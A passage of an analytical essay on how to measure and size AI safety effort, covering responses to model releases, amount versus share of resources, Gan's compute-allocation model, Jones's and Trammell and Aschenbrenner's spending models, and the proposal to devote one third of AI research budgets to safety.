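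Next, researchers would collect monthly counts of job applications, hires and grant approvals from well before each release until at least a year after it. Applications should change first and staff numbers last, which would help identify delays. Surveys could measure concern more directly. Search indices are available within days but are a poor substitute for counts.

The response to each release would then be

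r = (growth of S − growth of C) / g

where S is a safety count, C is the same count for a comparison field, g is the capability gain, and both growth rates are changes in logarithms. The logarithmic scale makes a field of 400 comparable with one of 1,000, and the comparison field removes growth that would have happened anyway. Habituation predicts that r falls with successive releases.

Suppose the comparison field grew by 10% after each of the two invented releases. At that rate, safety staff would have reached 440 after the earlier release and 1,100 after the later one without any special response. Only 60 of the 100 earlier hires and 50 of the 150 later hires were therefore extra. On the logarithmic scale, the extra growth was 0.128 and then 0.044. Dividing by gains of 1 and 0.5 gives r values of 0.128 and 0.089, a fall of 30%. Counting all hires, the response per unit of gain had seemed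 to triple, but most of the later hires would have happened anyway.

The comparison field should draw on similar donors and workers while having little to do with AI. Biosecurity is too closely tied to AI. Global health or farm animal welfare would be better, especially if the comparison is made within the same foundation, because its wealth and approval rules affect all its programs. The researchers would also need to check that AI safety was not taking people or money from the comparison field. If 20 animal welfare researchers moved into AI safety, S would rise and C would fall, so the test would exaggerate the response.

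Choosing g is harder. The researchers could use both perplexity and a broad index of test scores, and claim habituation only if r fell under both measures. They would also have to group releases that came close together, because giving each release its own window would count the same hires many times. With models appearing every eight days, grouping might leave only a handful of distinct jumps since 2022, too few to detect anything but a large change.

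If r did fall, the researchers would next test for specificity by measuring, in the same way, the reaction to a very different kind of AI event, such as a serious accident. A strong reaction from the same donors and employers would support habituation to new models. A weak reaction, together with a growing number of unanswered proposals, would suggest that the field was short of staff.

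## When the amount matters and when the share matters

Habituation concerns how people respond to AI progress, not whether safety work is keeping AI safe. The right way to measure whether it is depends on how the work provides protection. A published research method, a test of a new model and an objection at a company meeting work in different ways, and industry growth weakens some of them more than others.

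### Methods that everyone can use

The absolute amount of spending is the relevant measure for safety research that every company can use. If a lab spends $10 million developing a reliable way to detect when a model is lying and then publishes it, every company can use the method without using it up. When the industry doubles in size, the same research protects twice as many systems.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this property nonrivalry. Its example is testing wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion no matter how many experiments are under way. Safety equipment lacks this property because every laboratory needs its own.

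Safety methods can stop working as models change. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) points out that larger models are harder to interpret and that some kinds of robustness get worse as models grow. If researchers produce 100 useful methods a year and 30% of existing methods fail each year, the number of working methods settles at about 333. If faster progress raises the failure rate to 60%, it settles at about 167, and the field needs twice as much research to keep the same number of working methods. The amount of research needed therefore depends on how quickly models change, which is not the same as how much the industry spends.

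### Work that grows with the number of systems

For testing, monitoring and incident response, the useful measure is resources per system, because these activities have to grow with the number of AI systems and how much people use them. By Segreto's count, leading models came out almost five times as often in 2026 as in 2023. If every model needs the same tests, a testing staff that tripled over those years has 37% less time for each model.

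The right measure for monitoring is its share of computing power, because the amount needed grows with use. If a monitoring program needs 2% of the computing power of the AI agents it watches, ten times as many agents require ten times as much monitoring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, distinguishes between safety computing power that researchers use ahead of time to solve a problem and safety computing power that companies use while a system is running. The amount matters for the first, as with the lie detector, and the share matters for the second, as with laboratory safety equipment.

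Even for this kind of work, the industry's revenue or capital expenditure can be a poor denominator. A company that doubles its prices has no more incidents to investigate. Systems also differ in how much attention they need. Bengio and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful models and little bureaucracy for small, predictable ones, so average resources per model could safely fall if most new models are small. However, they warn that current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so the most powerful models may each need more testing than their predecessors did.

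### Work with a deadline

Some safety research is useful only if it is ready before the capability that makes it necessary. A way to check AI systems that do AI research will not help much if it arrives a year after companies have handed the research over to them. The value of such work therefore depends on the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research.

A constant share of resources keeps safety research in step with capabilities research only under certain assumptions. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away and safety researchers need exactly four years to prepare for it. Companies then quadruple the computing power they use for capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power, and its main scenario assumes that the speed of capabilities research grows with the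 square root of its computing power. On that assumption, the capability arrives in two years, and safety research has to go twice as fast.

| Speed of safety research grows with | Safety resources needed | Needed ratio of safety to capabilities resources |
|---|---|---|
| Its resources | 2 times as much | Halves |
| The square root of its resources | 4 times as much | Stays the same |
| The fourth root of its resources | 16 times as much | Quadruples |

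Safety work can still be ready on time when the ratio of safety to capabilities resources is falling, if extra safety resources are more productive than extra capabilities resources. If they are less productive, even a constant ratio is too low.

Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends directly on safety's share of computing power, not on the amount. Total computing power doubles every six months in the main scenario, so a safety team with a constant 5% share gets twice as much in that time but learns no faster. This assumption would make sense if every safety experiment had to use the company's newest and largest models, but much less sense for experiments that work on small ones. Raising the share also has diminishing returns. Going from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power.

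The same increase in safety's share can also reduce risk by different amounts, depending on where the extra computing power comes from. Taking it from capabilities research slows progress and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival date of each capability unchanged. In Gan's main comparison, a percentage point taken from capabilities research removes 25% more risk than one taken from customers, though it also delays the benefits of better models.

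In the same scenario, spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, cuts the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

More resources may not speed up safety research at all. Bengio and colleagues say that some safety problems may need leaps of progress, and that they do not know whether technical work can solve them in time. If the field lacks one crucial idea, doubling its staff could save years or no time at all. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe because it changes how firms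 divide those resources.

### Influence inside a company

Safety staff can also make AI safer by winning arguments about when to release a model or which teams get the chips. In these arguments, their share of staff plausibly matters more than their number. A company with 200 employees can hardly ignore 50 who threaten to resign, but a company with 5,000 could replace them.

In July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at companies building leading AI models signed an open letter about slowing automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). That number equals about 12% of the latest known headcounts of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, roughly 9,800 people. The share of those two companies' staff who signed was smaller, because some signers worked at Google, Meta and smaller companies. Signing also does not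 mean that someone works on safety.

People's positions may matter more than their number or share. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and he has far more say over a release than an ordinary researcher. A team of five that can block a release may have more influence than a hundred researchers who can only advise. But having a senior leader doesn't guarantee a team the resources it was promised. An OpenAI co-founder helped lead the superalignment team, which reportedly still got far less computing power than the company had promised.

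### Safety as a luxury

Two economic models address how much a whole society should give up for safety. In the first, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given year is roughly

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume, and x is the fraction they do consume. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, while α and β determine how strongly risk responds to technology and consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than both α and 1. These assumptions make it possible to reduce risk without reducing consumption as technology advances, and they give safety effort diminishing returns.

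Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. Suppose a society with those values could consume 100 units but gives up 10 of them for safety. If its potential consumption doubles to 200 and it still gives up 10%, its safety effort doubles to 20 units, but the risk doubles too. To keep risk constant, the society would have to give up about 73 units, or 36%. People would still be better off, because their consumption would rise from 90 to 127.

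The relevant measure in this model is therefore safety effort as a share of everything people could consume, not of AI spending. Safety effort also includes the benefits people forgo when they ban or delay risky technology. If a company holds back a profitable model for six months, the lost benefits count as safety effort even though they appear in no safety budget.

The share that people are willing to give up depends on how rich they are. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, while a good future becomes more worth protecting. Once it is worth giving up something for safety, the best policy satisfies

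C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where C is consumption, v is the value of civilization's future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation uses γ = 1.5. In the long run v is nearly constant, so when consumption quadruples, the left side halves and the risk has to halve as well.

Risk in this model first rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. At first, people are too poor to give up any consumption for safety, and risk grows with technology. Later they give up a growing share of their potential consumption. In the simulation, risk is now about 0.1% a year and begins to fall in roughly 25 years. In the long run, the fraction of potential consumption that people consume shrinks by 1.2% a year, but consumption still grows by 0.8% a year.

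Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that it may be unappealing that people in the simulation give up nothing for safety while risk is rising. They say a small change to the formula would fix this. A low safety share today could therefore be reasonable for a society that is not yet rich enough, but nothing in the model is a reason for the share to fall as that society gets richer.

The model grew out of a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains that the earlier version used an amount of safety goods, whereas the later one uses the fraction of output withheld from consumption. In the earlier version, risk rose with consumption and fell with safety goods. If the two effects are equally strong, only the ratio of safety goods to consumption matters. If consumption has the stronger effect, a constant ratio is not enough to keep risk from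 rising.

*Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes his objection that technology, not consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The newer formula largely meets this objection by making risk depend directly on technology. It does not resolve another objection, raised by a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion, that fear of losing to a competitor can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. The model has a single planner and no rivals, so it is a better guide to what society should do than to what AI companies will do.

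### The value of avoiding a 1% risk

The economist Charles Jones asks directly how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the figures that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost:

1. The agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million.
2. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).
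3. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income every year could be worthwhile.

The third step assumes that the spending works, so Jones adds assumptions about how well it works. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over a decade. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent would eliminate half of the removable risk that remains. The first year's worth would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second to 0.625% and the third to about 0.56%.

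With these diminishing returns, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk.

The optimal amount also falls if spending is much less effective than in the main case, because the money achieves little, or if it is much more effective, because less money is enough. In the main case, spending a year's GDP eliminates 50% of the avoidable risk. The optimal amount is 7.2% of GDP if that spending eliminates only 20% of the risk, and 12.5% if it eliminates 80%.

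Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In a later presentation, Jones said that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify.

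Although Jones gives his answer as a percentage of GDP, risk in his model depends on the total amount spent. GDP matters because it determines how much people have to sacrifice, and the size of the AI industry is not in the model. If $100 billion is a third of 1% of GDP, his main answer comes to about $4.7 trillion a year, more than six times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Probably no one could spend that much usefully on safety research, given the shortage of people that Coefficient Giving already reports. The simulations are better evidence that current spending is too low than of exactly how much to spend.

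### At least a third of AI research

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to funding for capabilities. If the rest goes to capabilities, a one-third share means one dollar for safety for every two for capabilities. The Logic reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, or a share of one half.

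Bengio and colleagues do not derive the figure from a model like Jones's. They argue more generally that people are putting vast resources into making AI powerful and far less into making it safe, and they cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Still, a fraction has practical advantages. A fixed requirement of $100 million would be trivial for Google and impossible for a small startup, while a fraction suits both and grows automatically with their budgets.

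It also makes relabeling attractive. Consider a company with an AI research budget of $9 billion that spends $450 million of it, or 5%, on safety. It could reach one third in either of two ways without changing anyone's work:

- It could enlarge the numerator by classifying another $2.55 billion as safety, for example its work on making models more reliable. Bengio and colleagues include robustness and reducing bias in their list of research areas, so some of this would be legitimate.
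- It could shrink the denominator by moving $7.65 billion of model training from research to product development, leaving an official research budget of $1.35 billion.

Later versions of the demand use different denominators. IDAIS (2023), a series of international meetings of AI scientists, called for developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, without mentioning ethics, and for governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. In June 2024, Hinton asked companies for 20% to 30% of their computing resources, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He later told CBS News that the share should be "like a third" of their computing power. CBS News asked the AI companies named in its report how much of their computing power they used for safety, and none gave a number.

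The AI Futures Project's proposal gives customers at least 70% of a company's computing power and safety research at least 25%, leaving no more than 5% for capabilities research. The table compares the proposal with the starting point in Gan's model and with a company that devotes a third of its research computing power to safety. The proposal's 25% is a much stronger demand than that third because it is a share of the company's total computing power.

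| Use of computing power | Customers | Capabilities research | Safety research | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 45% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| One third of research, same customer share | 45% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 5% | 25% | 83% |

The first row is an assumption, but Gan also cites an Anthropic figure that about 6% of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, Anthropic would have to increase the share more than fivefold to reach a third.

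To discourage companies from relabeling capabilities research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety computing power. A company that secretly used this computing power for capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less useful. The project therefore suggests setting the requirement at about 5% at first, so that little would be lost even if companies misused all of it, and raising it once the rules work.

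A fixed fraction also does not depend on how dangerous a company's systems are. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes moving resources out of risky automated AI research only after that research passes a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues want strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, but their one-third target applies at every level of capability. A threshold fits the danger better, but a fraction allows safety research to begin before the danger arrives, which matters most for work with a deadline.

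### Does a falling share make safety more neglected?

Donors who try to do as much good as possible often look for neglected problems, because they think extra money does the most good where little is being spent. The usual reason is diminishing returns, since the first donors can fund the best projects and later donors have to choose among the rest. Neglectedness in this sense depends on the absolute amount already spent. In Jones's model, the second year's worth of GDP reduces risk by half as much as the first, however much companies spend on AI.

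*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compared Jones's results with the roughly $100 million the world spent on AI safety in 2024. The post concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, or more than three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If all safety spending grows sixfold by the end of 2026, as Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to do, the range falls to about 500 to 2,500 times. By this measure, safety has become much less neglected, even though grants have fallen relative to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

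A commenter on the post objected that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, far less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using the standard values of American policy, not comparing charities. The objection is sound for a donor choosing between causes, because a neglected problem is not always the best use of money.

Someone who worries about the falling share can reply that the problem itself grows with the industry. A simple formula for diminishing returns shows when this reply works:

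value of an extra dollar = k × P / S

Here P is the size of the problem, S is the amount already spent and k is a constant. If safety spending grows tenfold while the industry grows twentyfold, the ratio of safety spending to industry size halves.

| Growth of the problem | Value of an extra dollar for safety |
|---|---|
| None | Falls by 90% |
| With the square root of the industry (4.5 times) | Falls by 55% |
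| In proportion to the industry (20 times) | Doubles |

If the problem grows in proportion to the industry, the ratio of safety to industry spending is the right guide to where extra money does the most good. If the problem grows more slowly than the industry, the ratio can fall while extra safety money becomes less valuable. In this example, the problem has to grow about tenfold before an extra dollar for safety does as much good as it did at the start.

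How fast the problem grows depends on what the industry spends its money on. In Gan's model, the danger depends on how capable AI is, so it does not increase when a company triples its revenue by selling the same AI system to more people. Those sales could still triple the monitoring work. A company that spends the same money on training a much more capable system may create problems that no existing method can solve.
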